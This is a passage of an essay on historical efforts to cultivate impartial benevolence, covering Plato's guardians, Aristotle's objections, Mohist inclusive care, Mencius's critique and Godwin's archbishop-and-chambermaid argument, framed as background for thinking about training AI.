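# Historical attempts to raise impartially benevolent people, and what they imply for training AI

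## What would count as raising an impartially benevolent person?

Impartial benevolence is concern for the good of everyone whom one's actions affect, with no extra weight for oneself, one's family or one's group. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether morality requires it, but a few movements have tried to produce it by raising or re-educating people. Each programme has a target and a training process. The target is the character or conduct the programme aims to produce, and the training process is everything its organisers do to produce it, including teaching, example, reward, punishment and living arrangements. Developers who train AI systems also choose a target and a process, which is one reason to look at how the human attempts went.

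Four cases, far apart in time and place, left enough of a record to examine. The Mohists, followers of the teacher Mozi, were active in China from the late fifth century BCE until about 221 BCE, when the empire was unified. They taught *jian ai*, or inclusive care, the norm that one's concern should include everyone, which is translated in older English books as "universal love". In London in 1793, the political writer William Godwin argued that if an archbishop and a chambermaid were caught in a fire, one should save the archbishop first, because his books improve thousands of readers, even if the chambermaid is one's own mother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) calls the example "infamous". Godwin led no community, but his critics asked whether anybody could or should live like that, and he later changed the argument.

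Settlers founded the first kibbutz, a collective settlement in what is now Israel, in 1910. For much of the twentieth century, most kibbutzim raised their children in shared children's houses, where the children slept apart from their parents. In the Soviet Union, from the 1917 revolution until the state's end in 1991, the Communist Party tried to form a "new man" who would put the collective before himself. Schools, youth organisations and workplaces took part, and allied states such as East Germany copied much of the programme.

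### Standard, motive and conduct

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a definition of impartiality by the philosopher Bernard Gert. A person is impartial towards a group in some respect, such as sharing out food, if and only if their actions in that respect do not depend at all on which members of the group gain or lose by them. The entry gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She cares for her children equally and judges the applicants equally on merit, but she still prefers her own children to everyone else's. A claim that someone is impartial therefore has to specify towards whom and in what respect. Gert's definition also does not require benevolence, since someone who let all the hungry starve alike would satisfy it.

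The benevolence has to come from a principle like Henry Sidgwick's. Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held it self-evident that from the point of view of the universe one individual's good matters no more than another's. He added that rational beings ought to aim at the general good rather than one part of it. A person can accept this principle without living by it. Having an impartial standard means judging acts by everyone's good, having an impartial motive means feeling equal concern for everyone, and impartial conduct means treating people even-handedly. People can have any one of these without the others.

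Suppose a teacher marks exams for a class that includes her own daughter. She believes marks should reflect the work because honest marking is best for all the children, so her standard is impartial. She badly wants her daughter to come top, so her motive is partial. But she covers the names and marks fairly, so her conduct is impartial. A colleague marks just as fairly, but only because an inspector re-marks a sample. Otherwise he would favour his friends' children. That evening the teacher helps only her daughter with algebra. Her conduct is now partial, but it may still fit her standard if children in general do best when each has a parent who takes particular trouble over them.

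Many moral philosophers reason as she does. Brad Hooker distinguishes using impartial benevolence to guide decisions directly from assessing rules impartially, and argues that rules which pass the impartial test leave considerable room for partiality. Frank Jackson argues that someone devoted to the general good does best by concentrating on a small group of particular people. Godwin, too, came to rely on the distinction between standard and motive.

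What counts as success therefore depends on whether a programme wanted people to agree with the standard, to act in line with it, or to have the motive behind it. Agreement is easy to get, and supervision can produce much of the conduct. The motive is harder to produce, and nobody can observe it directly. The closest thing to good evidence of it is probably that people make sacrifices to help outsiders when no one is checking and no one will reward them.

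Some philosophers doubt that anyone should want to be impartially benevolent. James Griffin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that people cannot flourish without developing a large measure of partiality, which they cannot switch on and off at will. Whether impartial benevolence is good and whether anyone can achieve it are separate questions, but Griffin connects them. He argues that since "ought" implies "can", nothing beyond the motivational range of a normal human being can be a duty. Applying this argument requires a premise about how wide that range is, and the historical cases have some bearing on that.

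### Why devotion to a group is not enough

Imagine a commune of three hundred people, any of whom would go hungry for any other. They are impartial among themselves, at least about food. Then the harvest fails in the next valley. The commune's spare grain could keep a hundred strangers alive through the winter, or it could make the winter more comfortable for the members. A member who votes to keep the grain, then gives his own share to a sick comrade, gives no weight to his own interests, but he also gives none to the strangers' lives.

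Loyalty to one's family, community or country is a standard example of partiality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because it means feeling and acting differently towards one set of people than towards humanity in general. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen calls impartiality closed when the assessment stays within a fixed group, and open when it also gives adequate attention to the viewpoints of outsiders. Communes, social classes and states are all fixed groups in this sense, and impartiality within a larger group is still closed. In-group bias, which means treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, can even grow as selfishness shrinks, because people who have given up private interests can devote more effort to the group's quarrels. A programme whose graduates would die for one another would be impressive, but that alone would not be evidence of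 impartiality.

### Plato's common children and Aristotle's reply

The European argument over whether upbringing can widen affection goes back to the fourth century BCE. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates plans a city whose guardians, the men and women who defend and rule it, share their education, duties and children. In Paul Shorey's translation, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, officials take the newborns to a common nursery in a separate quarter of the city, bring the mothers in when they have milk, and do everything they can to stop them from recognising their own infants. No parent may know which child is theirs. A man calls every child born in the seventh or the tenth month after he became a bridegroom "son" or "daughter", and those children call him father. Children born in the same period regard one another as brothers and sisters. The guardians eat together and own neither houses nor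 land.

The purpose is to unify the city. Plato thinks a city is divided when the same event makes some citizens grieve and others rejoice, and that this happens because people use the word "mine" of different things. When a man hurts his finger, the whole man feels the pain, and the best city is like that. Each guardian will regard every other guardian as a relative. They will have no reason for lawsuits over property and kin, and a young man will not strike an older one who might be his father. Plato thus keeps family feeling but extends it to all the guardians. Besides using these family names, the children will hear from birth what they owe to the people they call father.

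Even if Plato's scheme had worked perfectly, it would have fallen well short of impartial benevolence. It covers only one class in one city. It excludes the farmers and craftsmen, who are the majority, and the infants of inferior guardians, whom the officials "dispose of in secret". Abroad, the guardians must spare fellow Greeks and not enslave them or destroy their houses, which was generous for the time. But barbarians remain "enemies by nature", and the guardians may treat them as Greeks then treated one another.

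Even if Plato's city had succeeded, it would not have shown what upbringing can do. Book VI of the *Republic* compares the city's founders to painters who wipe the tablet clean of existing manners before they draw new ones, which suggests great faith in training. But the rulers also breed the guardians as a huntsman breeds dogs, using rigged lots to pair the best with the best, so no observer could say whether breeding or upbringing had made the guardians devoted.

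Aristotle's *Politics* gives several arguments, of unequal strength, against Plato's proposal that the guardians hold their children in common. All the guardians together may call a boy "mine", but it does not follow that each of them means it as a father does. Aristotle also argues that what belongs to the most people gets the least care, because everybody expects somebody else to do the work, just as a large staff of servants can be less use than a small one. Citizens with a thousand sons apiece will neglect them all alike, which would still be impartial by Gert's definition. Aristotle thinks it better to be somebody's real cousin than a son on these terms. He also expects love to become "watery", like a little sweet wine in a great deal of water. In his view, people care for something mainly because it is their own and because it is the only one they have, and Plato's arrangement removes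 both reasons.

Aristotle's wine comparison needs a further premise to show that shared children would be neglected. Suppose a thousand men each have one unit of fatherly affection and spread it evenly over a thousand boys. Each boy gets a thousandth of a unit from each man, which adds up to one unit, as much as he would get from a single devoted father. The boy would be neglected only if such weak affection never moved anyone to act, or if each man left the boy's care to the others. Whether weak affection moves people is a question about human feeling, and may be what Aristotle has in mind when he calls the wine imperceptible. Leaving the care to others is a problem of organisation, which a city could solve by giving every child a named carer.

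Aristotle also expects people to find out whose children are whose, because children look like their parents. He cites a report that in part of Upper Libya, where wives are held in common, people assign children to fathers by likeness. His only evidence about how communal arrangements turn out is that people who hold everything in common quarrel more than people who do not. He partly explains this away by remarking that we most readily take offence at those we deal with every day, as fellow travellers do.

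Aristotle objects to Plato's plan for shared families and property on several grounds, and it is not obvious which he thought most basic. He calls self-love a feeling that nature implants, and he blames quarrels on human wickedness, not on private property. He also criticizes the method. He finds it strange that Plato, who designed a system of education, should expect to improve citizens by rules about families and property when philosophy, customs and laws could do it. He says the legislator's special business is to create a benevolent disposition, so that people will own things privately and share their use. He rejects the aim as well, calling it a false notion of unity. He had no way to test any of this, and he admits that seeing such a state being built would throw great light on the subject. The kibbutz founders, who raised children in common, later provided something close to that.

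### Four explanations for a failure

When a programme of this kind falls short, at least four causes are possible, and Aristotle's chapters already contain three of them.

Perhaps human motivation cannot change enough to make people impartially benevolent. Modern defenders of this fixed-nature explanation can cite kin selection, the theory that evolution favours helping relatives because they share one's genes. If the explanation is right, attempts using quite different methods in unrelated cultures should fall short in the same way. Small children should show partiality without being taught it, and people trained to be impartial should become partial again when the pressure on them lifts. A few saintly volunteers would be only weak evidence against this view, because people already inclined to impartial concern may have joined and stayed. Members' children are a better test of what the group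 itself did to people, since they never chose the life. A whole generation of them growing up impartial would be hard for this view to explain.

According to the training-process explanation, attempts failed because their methods taught or rewarded something other than impartial concern. For example, a school that marks pupils on how warmly they speak of mankind will teach them to speak warmly, but not necessarily to care. If this explanation is right, graduates should be good at whatever their trainers actually rewarded, and institutions with the same ideal but different methods should get different results. Changing the method should also change the results with the same sort of people. Good conduct that stops when inspection stops fits this explanation, but it fits the fixed-nature explanation equally well.

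Some programmes never aimed at impartiality. Much of the evidence for this is available before the training starts, in the instructions in the founding documents and lessons about whom to care about and whom to fight. We should expect such programmes to produce strong solidarity within the group and no improvement, or a decline, in concern for outsiders. Plato's guardians would have been an example. Calling this outcome a failure is a little unfair to the organisers, because they intended it.

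An outside event, such as a conquest, a ban or a debt crisis, may also end a programme that was working. Timing is the most important evidence of this. We would expect to see the wanted character before the event and the decline after it. We would also expect sister communities that escaped the event to carry on, and members who scattered to keep their habits for a while.

The collapse of these programmes does little to show which of the four explanations is right. Evidence favours one explanation over another only if that explanation made it more likely. Suppose a commune had a 90% chance of closing within a century whether the obstacle was human nature, bad methods, a narrow target or hostile surroundings. Its closure would then leave the odds between the explanations unchanged. The true figures will differ, but the differences are probably small, because most communes close sooner or later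 whatever they teach. Closure is also a fact about an institution, while the question is about people. A commune can go bankrupt even if all its members are impartial, and a party can rule for seventy years without producing any impartial people.

The causes can also reinforce each other. If most people cannot feel what a programme wants them to feel, organisers who must show results may start to reward the appearance of it, and then human nature and bad method both contribute to the failure. To tell how much each contributed, one needs to compare how people who went through the programme treated strangers with how similar people who did not go through it treated them, both while the institution lasted and after it had gone.

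## What did the Mohists ask of people, and was it against human nature?

The Mohists thought a society could teach its members to care about everyone, and that rulers could bring this about within a generation. Most of what we know about their plan comes from the *Mozi*, a collection of writings by anonymous followers. Knoblock and Riegel (2013), who translated its ethical and political chapters, date the documents from the late fifth to the late third century BCE, when rival Chinese states were fighting for territory. Each of the Mohists' ten main doctrines had three essays under one title, and chapters 14 to 16 are the essays on inclusive care.

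### From leaving others alone to feeding the hungry

Chapter 14 compares a sage who wants to end disorder to a doctor, who has to find the cause of an illness before treating it. On this account, disorder arises because people care about themselves and not about each other. A son who cares only for himself harms his father when he can gain by it, and a father does the same to his son. A thief cares for his own household, so he steals from other people's. Ministers attack each other's families, and lords attack each other's states, for the same reason. In this view, all of this would stop if everybody cared about others as they care about themselves.

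Readers at the time already condemned the bad son and the thief. But many of them admired the nobleman who won wealth and honour for his clan in battle, and the writer wants them to class him with the thief. Defoort (2005), in *The Growing Scope of Jian 兼*, points out that they could have answered that the nobleman fights for his relatives, so he resembles the devoted son more than the selfish one. The Mohists did not discuss this answer in chapter 14, but they could hardly have accepted it. They condemned wars of aggression on the same grounds as robbery and murder, and a man's loyalty to his own clan does not help the people whose city he attacks.

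Defoort mainly argues that the duty widens from chapter to chapter. Chapter 14 mostly asks people to stop harming one another. Chapter 15 adds a duty to benefit others, and the writer worries about the strong overpowering the weak and the rich insulting the poor, who had no relationship of mutual favours with the aristocracy. By chapter 16, the Mohists expect people to support old men who have no sons and to see that orphans grow up. They treat inclusion (*jian*) as a value in its own right and contrast it with exclusion (*bie*). The phrase *jian ai* occurs only once in the three chapters, in chapter 16, where the writer compares the ancient King Wen's care to the sun and moon, which shine on everyone.

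Other scholars read the sequence differently. Angus Graham thought that chapter 14 was a late summary and that chapter 16 was a version that one Mohist sect had watered down for politicians. Ding Weixiang thinks that the Mohists began with a radical demand for self-sacrifice and softened it as they adapted to the values around them. The disagreement matters because we would expect such a retreat if people had tried equal concern and found it beyond them. Defoort's case for growth seems stronger. Chapter 15 shares wording with both the others, while chapters 14 and 16 share almost none, which is easy to explain if each writer expanded the previous essay. Chapter 14 also argues at length for the comparison with medicine, which nobody later disputed and which the later essays drop. Defoort admits that many of the signs of development are inconclusive even when combined. But if she is right,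 the Mohists responded to their critics by asking more of people.

### How much did inclusive care demand?

Some of the Mohists' wording is extreme. In chapter 15 they tell people to regard other people as they regard themselves, and other families and states as they regard their own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi* reads this roughly literally, as saying that people ought to be concerned for others' welfare without distinguishing between self, associates and strangers. A person who managed that would have the full impartial motive.

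The examples are much milder. Chris Fraser writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism* that in practice the Mohists ask people to avoid harming others, to be good fathers, sons, brothers, ministers or rulers, to help friends and neighbours in need, and to look after those who have no family. He compares this to what many people in liberal democracies would call common decency. The Mohists expected only rulers and officials to work equally for everyone. They also counted kind fathers and devoted sons as part of social order, one of the three goods they wanted to promote, along with wealth and a large population. A policy that made fathers treat their own children like strangers would therefore fail by the Mohists' own standard.

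A later Mohist text, chapter 44, reconciles the wording with the examples by separating care from benefit. People should care equally for everyone but benefit some more than others, depending on how they are related. Suppose a Mohist has one dose of medicine, and his father and a stranger are equally ill. He may give it to his father, because it is a son's job to look after his father. His equal care for the stranger might show in other ways. He would not steal the stranger's medicine to get his father a second dose, he would be as glad to hear of the stranger's recovery as of his father's, and he would want the stranger to have a son or a neighbour with the same duty. His conduct is partial, but it follows an impartial standard, and his motive is supposed to be impartial too.

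Fraser doubts that the Mohists needed people to care equally about everyone. The Mohists judged conduct by whether it benefits everyone, and he thinks people would probably do that better if they cared more about those close to them, provided that they still gave strangers courtesy, help in emergencies and freedom from interference. It is hard to picture a kind father who cares no more about his own children than about a stranger's. The Mohists never seriously considered concern that includes everyone but comes in degrees, partly because they contrasted inclusive care with "exclusion", by which they meant despising and hurting outsiders. Their arguments therefore show only that inclusive care is better than no concern at all.

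The doctrine may have meant something less than equal concern. The philosopher Loy Hui-chieh distinguishes an equal concern to benefit everyone, an equal concern to help everyone in need, and a refusal to harm anyone. In *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, a post on the Chinese philosophy blog Warp, Weft, and Way, Dan Robins tests the second with an elderly couple who would be destitute without their children's support. If that support counts as helping, equal concern to help would oblige the children to do as much for every other old couple, which the Mohists plainly did not believe. If it does not count, inclusive care would require the children to support their parents only after they had stopped doing so. A refusal to harm is too weak, since the Mohists constantly talk about benefiting people. Robins concludes that if equal concern and family duties cannot be reconciled, we should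 drop the idea that the Mohists wanted equal concern, because there is much better evidence that they endorsed family duties.

That seems right about what ordinary people had to do, but it doesn't fully explain the sentences about regarding others as oneself. Whether inclusive care was against human nature depends on what those sentences mean. Many people manage common decency without special training, but feeling equally for everyone would take what Fraser calls "a heroic feat of social engineering".

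### How rulers were to bring it about

The Mohists thought people mostly want to do what is right and fight because they disagree about what that is. Their remedy was to unify moral judgments from the top. The wisest and worthiest person becomes sovereign and appoints lords, who appoint officials, down to the head of each village. Everyone reports good and bad conduct to their superiors and calls right what their superiors call right, but also has a duty to admonish a superior who makes a mistake. Villagers drop their bad ways of speaking and acting and copy the district head's good ones. He copies the lord, who copies the sovereign, who must conform to Heaven, a deity that cares for everyone alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to learning a language, in which a learner imitates a competent speaker and gets praise or correction.

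Superiors backed up the example by praising and promoting those who conformed and punishing those who did not or who formed factions. The Mohists also encouraged belief in ghosts who reward the good and punish the wicked. In one chapter Mozi argues that people should behave as if the ghosts exist even if they do not, because society benefits.

They also relied on people's tendency to return good for good and harm for harm. In chapter 16 the writer quotes an old ode about throwing someone a peach and getting a plum in return. Reciprocity can encourage a good deal of decency between neighbours, but it gives people little reason to help orphans and childless old men, who probably can't return the favour. According to Defoort, the Mohists addressed this problem in the later chapters on Heaven's intent, where Heaven accepts offerings from all peoples, cares for all of them in return, and rewards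 those who do the same. A person who feeds an orphan can then expect a reward from Heaven.

Finally, the Mohists argued with people. They expected a benevolent person who heard a better reason to accept it and change. Their evidence for this trust in moral motives comes from a group of later dialogues. Fraser's *The Ethics of the Mohist "Dialogues"* cites their example of a man who sits down by the road with a load of grain and cannot get up again. They say any gentleman who saw him would help, simply because it is right. In another passage, Mozi argues that nobody would trade his life for an empire, yet people kill each other over a single statement, so they must value morality more than life. This is a poor argument for benevolence, because people who kill each other over a statement may be proud or frightened, and even if they are sincere, they are not being kind.

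By contrast, Yao (2024), in *What Is the "Similarity" of Humankind?*, reads the Mohists as thinking that all humans share self-interest, and as using wealth, honours and punishments to control it. Some passages support Yao, including one in which Mozi says that people led by riches from the front and pursued by punishments from behind could not fail to conform. But the roadside example does not fit a theory of pure self-interest. The Mohists addressed their essays on inclusive care to doubters, which may be why they appeal so often to motives that even a doubter would admit to having.

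The Mohists' claim that rulers could spread inclusive care within a generation rests on three stories of subjects who starved themselves, wore shabby clothes or went to their deaths to please lords with odd tastes. The Mohists argued that inclusive care is easier than any of these and benefits the person who practises it, so people should take it up quickly once rulers favour it. The stories show that approval from above can change behaviour fast, but not that it changes what people value. A courtier who diets to please his lord would presumably stop under a lord with other tastes. Rewards of this kind could produce caring conduct without the motive, and may even weaken the wish to help.

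The Mohists understood the difference between real concern and acting for reward. In the dialogues, a ruler asks Mozi which of two sons to make his heir, the one who loves study or the one who likes to share his wealth. Mozi replies that he can't tell yet, because they may be acting for reward or praise, just as a fisherman who bends over the water is not bowing to the fish. He advises the ruler to watch his sons for longer and compare their intentions with their results. Elsewhere, a critic calls Mozi crazy for doing right when neither people nor ghosts reward him, and Mozi asks whether the critic would prefer a servant who works only when his master is looking. The Mohists therefore had a reasonable test for real concern, but it would have been hard to apply in the society they planned, where superiors would be watching everyone all the time.

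The Mohists tended to treat moral failure as a lack of skill. A carpenter who cannot saw straight keeps his marking line and goes on practising, and they thought a person who fails to live by the doctrine should do the same. If inclusive care did not catch on, they would have blamed the training, not human nature, and in chapter 16 they complain that no ruler delights in the doctrine. As far as surviving accounts show, no state adopted the whole programme for a generation, so their prediction went untested.

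### Choosing a caretaker

In the best-known argument in chapter 16, Mozi tries to show that people who reject inclusive care already prefer it. A man putting on his armour for a war he may not survive, or leaving on a mission to a distant state, has to entrust his parents, wife and children to somebody. One candidate believes in inclusion and feeds his friends when they are hungry, clothes them when cold and nurses them when ill. The other believes in exclusion and does none of this. In Philip Ivanhoe's translation, which Warp, Weft, and Way reproduces, Mozi says that on such a question "there are no fools in all the world". He argues that even a critic of inclusive care would choose the inclusive man, and so contradict his own stated view.

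The argument works only because the traveller has so few candidates. Suppose he could also choose a neighbour who loves her own children most but keeps her promises, or his own brother, who would put the traveller's family before any other. In a famine, a hundred people are hungry, including five members of the traveller's family, and the caretaker has food for ten. A caretaker with strictly equal concern for everyone could give each person a tenth of what they need, or hold a lottery in which each has a one in ten chance of being fed. The brother would feed all five relatives and have food left for five others. A traveller who cares mainly about his family should choose the brother.

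A Mohist could reply that an inclusive caretaker who promised to look after the family would take on special duties towards them. This reply saves the argument, but it relies on the mild reading of inclusive care. The traveller's choice then counts against complete indifference to other people's families but doesn't support equal concern.

People can also want others to be inclusive without being inclusive themselves, as a thief would like to have honest neighbours. Fraser explains in his encyclopedia entry that the Mohists saw a contradiction here because they assumed that anyone choosing how others should behave was choosing a way of life for the whole society, themselves included. Chad Hansen has defended a reading of this kind and Bryan Van Norden has disputed it. If the assumption holds, the argument shows that people with entirely partial motives can have good reason to endorse an impartial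 standard. They might support it as they would support a fire brigade, without knowing whose house will burn, and still love their own families best.

The Mohists used a related argument to answer the worry that inclusive care would make people neglect their parents. A devoted son wants others to treat his parents well, so he should first treat theirs well, since they will respond in kind. This is sensible advice among families who will keep meeting each other. It is less convincing when a son has only one blanket to give, and his own elderly mother and a stranger's elderly mother in a distant town are both cold. The argument also gives him a reason to behave better without giving him an impartial motive, because he helps the stranger's mother in order to help his own.

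### Life in the Mohist order

Although the Mohists could not reorganise a state, they formed several disciplined groups during the fourth and third centuries BCE, each under a grand master, or *juzi*. Recruits studied and trained, and the group might then place them in government posts or in the army, probably in a Mohist regiment. Members with jobs sent money back to the group, which could expel those who failed in their duties. Early texts mention six groups that quarrelled over doctrine, so Mohist training evidently did not produce the single standard of right and wrong that the Mohists thought a whole empire could share.

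Mohists lived plainly, and some went to extremes. The *Zhuangzi*, a largely Daoist collection, describes later Mohists in rough clothes and straw sandals who worked day and night until they had no flesh on their calves. Their model was Yu, an ancient king famous for wearing himself out for his people, and they held that anyone who could not live like this did not deserve to be called a Mohist. This account comes from an unsympathetic outsider. The *Mozi* itself does not directly recommend such self-sacrifice, and at least one of its texts rejects it.

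The dialogues do move in that direction, however. Earlier essays ask people to share their surplus labour and goods. In the dialogues, Mozi no longer mentions a surplus and describes morality as using one's strength to work for others and one's wealth to share with them. When a friend urges him to give up because nobody else does what is right, he answers that if nine of a man's ten sons sit idle, the tenth has to work harder. He also tells his followers to remove joy, anger, sorrow and other feelings that bias judgment, and to let benevolence and righteousness guide them. Fraser thinks the dialogues may have been a handbook for adherents, while the earlier essays were more like public pamphlets. That would explain why the Mohists asked so much more of their members than of everybody else.

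The most striking anecdotes about the order are in the *Lüshi chunqiu*, a compendium that scholars at the court of Qin finished in about 239 BCE. In one, a Mohist named Fu Tun has his own son executed. Another, one of a body of stories about the dedication and heroism of Mohist bands, is about the followers of Meng Sheng, a Mohist leader. If both stories are accurate, Fu Tun's act suggests that a Mohist could refuse to favour his own child, but a rigid attachment to rules could produce the same refusal without any concern for other people's welfare. Meng Sheng's followers might have been devoted to their master or to the order, which would make their devotion a case of loyalty to a group.

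It is hard to know how much to trust such stories. Because it is unusual for a father to have his son executed, people record and repeat the story, but nobody wrote down what Mohist fathers ordinarily did for their sons. The compilers wanted examples of conduct to admire or discuss, and had no reason to look for typical Mohists. The stories probably do show that the Mohists had a reputation for severity by 239 BCE, which is some evidence that they behaved severely but little evidence of how common such behaviour was.

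The Mohists' military work is better evidence of concern for outsiders. They became experts in withstanding sieges and went to help small states that larger ones were threatening. Loyalty to family or homeland does not explain why they would risk their lives for a city that was not their own. But they also belonged to an organisation that trained them, found them jobs and could expel them, and they may have wanted pay or glory. Still, of everything we know about the Mohists, this comes closest to sacrifice for strangers.

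None of this shows that Mohist training made people impartial. Members seem to have joined as students or adults, so the order may have attracted people who were already unusually public-spirited. The expulsions would then have removed many of those who were not. The surviving accounts do not describe a second generation that grew up among Mohists without having chosen to join.

### Mencius and Yi Zhi

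Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BCE, made the most famous attack on inclusive care. He complained that the teachings of Mozi and of Yang Zhu, whose slogan was "for oneself", filled the world. In the same passage (3B9, which Warp, Weft, and Way quotes in Van Norden's translation), he says that Yang's teaching amounts to having no ruler, that Mozi's amounts to having no father, and that people without fathers and rulers are animals. If Mencius meant that Mohists behaved as though they had no fathers, the charge conflicts with their own texts, which repeatedly call for sons to be devoted. He may have meant instead that a man who feels no more for his father than for anyone else does not really have a father, however well he behaves. That objection is harder to answer, but it applies only if the Mohists wanted people to feel equally for everyone.

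In a longer exchange, 3A5, a Mohist named Yi Zhi wanted to meet Mencius, and the two argued through one of Mencius's students. Mohists taught that funerals should be cheap, but Mencius had heard that Yi Zhi gave his parents lavish ones. He said that Yi Zhi had served his parents in a way that Yi Zhi himself despised. Yi Zhi replied with a Confucian saying that the ancient rulers cared for the people as one cares for a baby. He took this to mean that people should care for everyone alike but give that care to their parents first. This is close to the position in chapter 44 of the *Mozi* that care has no degrees but its practice begins with those close by.

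Mencius asked whether Yi Zhi really believed that people feel the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for a brother's child. He took the saying to mean only that the common people need guidance, as a baby does when it is crawling towards a well. He added that Heaven gives living things one root, while Yi Zhi gives them two. He did not explain what he meant by a root, and commentators have disagreed about it since.

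According to Yao, the Han dynasty commentator Zhao Qi and the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi thought the root was a person's parents. On this reading, everyone comes from one set of parents, so love has to start there and weaken with distance, but Yi Zhi gave strangers' parents the same standing as his own. Jeffrey Riegel, quoted in *Ambivalence of Family and Disunity of Virtues in Mencius' Political Philosophy* (Jiang, 2020), reads the grammar differently and takes Yi Zhi himself to be "dual-rooted", because he has divided a naturally whole love in two. On both readings, Mencius is saying that equal care goes against the way Heaven made people.

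David Nivison took the roots to be sources of moral guidance. Mencius relied on one, the natural responses of the heart. Yi Zhi had two, because he followed his heart when he buried his parents but followed a doctrine unconnected to it when he talked about care. Li Wei, whom Yao follows, identifies Yi Zhi's other root as self-interest, which the Mohists supposedly tried to turn into a basis for morality. Nivison's reading is the most interesting for anyone who wants to train people, because it predicts that someone who has learned an impartial doctrine will recite it sincerely and then act on older feelings when something important happens, such as the death of a parent.

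Yi Zhi seems to have done just that, but he is a single case, and we know about him only from a book that Mencius's followers preserved. He broke the rule about cheap funerals. His version of inclusive care let him do more for his parents than for others, so an expensive burial did not obviously violate it. Mencius's question about the nephew is a stronger objection. He was surely right that most people feel more for a brother's child. Whether this refutes the Mohists depends on what they meant by *ai*, the word for care, which Fraser thinks usually refers to a dispassionate concern for someone's welfare. A woman can feel much fonder of her nephew than of the neighbour's baby and still think it would be equally bad if either drowned.

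Mencius, the leading critic of inclusive care, agreed with the Mohists that people naturally have some concern for outsiders and that rulers should build on it. Jiang argues that Mencius's own view had two roots, family affection and a general sympathy that does not depend on it. To persuade a king to govern kindly, Mencius reminded him of the pity the king had felt for an ox on its way to sacrifice. He also believed that anyone would be alarmed to see a stranger's child about to fall into a well. But he denied that concern for outsiders could or should equal what people feel for their own parents. If the Mohists wanted only common decency towards everyone, with special duties to family, then on Mencius's account of human nature they were asking for something possible.

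### Why the school disappeared

The state of Qin unified China in 221 BCE. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Mohist communities probably did not survive into the Qin dynasty, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the movement faded out by the middle of the Western Han (206 BCE to 24 CE). Graham suggested that unification took away the Mohists' political influence because there were no longer any small states for them to defend. The timing fits this explanation. Unification would have ended the Mohists' main practical work whether or not they were impartial, so their decline is weak evidence about human nature.

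Fraser accepts that unification hurt the Mohists but gives more weight to competition. By the Han dynasty, their rivals had adopted most of their attractive ideas. The Confucian minister Gongsun Hong, for example, defined benevolence partly as "inclusively caring without partiality". The Mohists still stood out for their hostility to music, ritual and every kind of luxury, and few people with power or money wanted to join a school that rejected these things.

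The ancient criticism supports this. Apart from Mencius, most critics of the Mohists said little about inclusive care and a lot about austerity. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, said that Mozi's focus on usefulness had blinded him to adornment. The *Zhuangzi* accuses the Mohists of going against the heart of everyone in the world, which Fraser reads as a criticism of their harsh way of life. It was mainly later Confucians, following Mencius, who focused their criticism on inclusive care and called it contrary to human nature.

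This is limited evidence against the idea that Mohism failed because nobody could bear to care about strangers. The *Mozi* records objections from people who had heard of inclusive care, and most of the objections are that it is good but too difficult to practise. Defoort finds echoes of this complaint in other early texts. Austerity also followed partly from inclusive care. The Mohists condemned court orchestras because the money could have fed and clothed common people, and anyone who gave a hungry stranger's needs the same weight as their own pleasures would have to give up many of those pleasures. Critics who disliked the austerity may have been objecting to what impartial concern requires in a poor country.

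Critics were also objecting to the Mohists' unusually narrow idea of a good life, which consisted of little more than material security and social peace. The Mohists never considered that music might be worth having once everyone had enough to eat. A movement with the same concern for strangers but a broader view of what is good for people could have allowed its members more enjoyment, and might have kept more of them.

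## Why did Godwin take back his attack on family affection?

William Godwin (1756–1836) thought that people would come to care about everyone's good by reasoning for themselves, rather than by learning what is right from a hierarchy of superiors, as the Mohists wanted. He also thought that governments mostly hindered this. He set out these views in *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice*, published in February 1793, but by 1801 he had withdrawn part of it. He still judged actions by everyone's good, but he no longer expected concern for it to be people's ordinary motive, and he accepted that parents should look after their children out of love.

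### The archbishop and the chambermaid

Godwin used "justice" to mean the whole of moral duty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000), his basic principle was that each person should do everything in their power for the benefit of the whole. His chapter *Of Justice* applies this to money. Suppose a man can spare ten pounds that his neighbour needs, and nobody else could put the money to better use. Godwin thought the neighbour may not simply take it, but has as complete a right to it as if he held the man's signed bond.

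Godwin also applied the rule to lives. In his example, a rescuer can save only one person from a fire, either an archbishop or his chambermaid. The archbishop is François Fénelon of Cambrai, who has just conceived *Telemachus*, a novel published in 1699 that criticised European monarchies. Godwin believed the book had cured thousands of readers of some error or vice, and that those readers had gone on to improve others. He concluded that the rescuer should save Fénelon even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's own mother, and that she should be willing to die in Fénelon's place. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my,'" Godwin asked, that could overturn an impartial judgment? In later editions he changed the chambermaid to a valet and the mother to a father, but Lamb points out in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality* (2006) that the argument stayed the same.

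Lamb also shows that Godwin gave two reasons for saving Fénelon, and only the first is clearly about consequences. The first is that Fénelon's books would do good, and the second is that Fénelon had more worth than his servant, much as a human being has more worth than an animal. If Fénelon had already written his last book, his usefulness would give the rescuer little reason to prefer him, but his greater worth would still count. The argument from usefulness fits impartial benevolence much better, because someone who cares equally about everyone's good has no obvious reason to favour the more distinguished man. The exception would be if refined people's happiness matters more, which Godwin seems to have thought.

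Godwin considered several defences of partiality, including gratitude to parents. He replied that a benefactor deserves esteem for helping any human being, and that if two men each rank their own benefactor above the other's, they cannot both be right. Another defence is that we know our relatives' virtues better than strangers'. Godwin thought this excused a mistaken preference without making it correct. In the third edition he warily accepted that people should ordinarily provide for their own families first, because society as it stands has no better way of making sure that everybody has someone to provide for them. So even a strict follower of Godwin would usually have fed his own children before a stranger's, though he was supposed to do it for this reason and not because they were his.

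### Teaching by reasons alone

In 1793 Godwin believed that clearly perceiving a moral truth is enough to make a person act on it. He thought of a conflict between reason and passion as a conflict between opinions. On this view, a man who wants to keep his spare ten pounds thinks his own pleasure in the money is worth more than his neighbour's relief. He can compare the two, find that he is wrong, and give the money away. Partiality is then an error that a teacher can correct roughly as they would correct a mistake in arithmetic.

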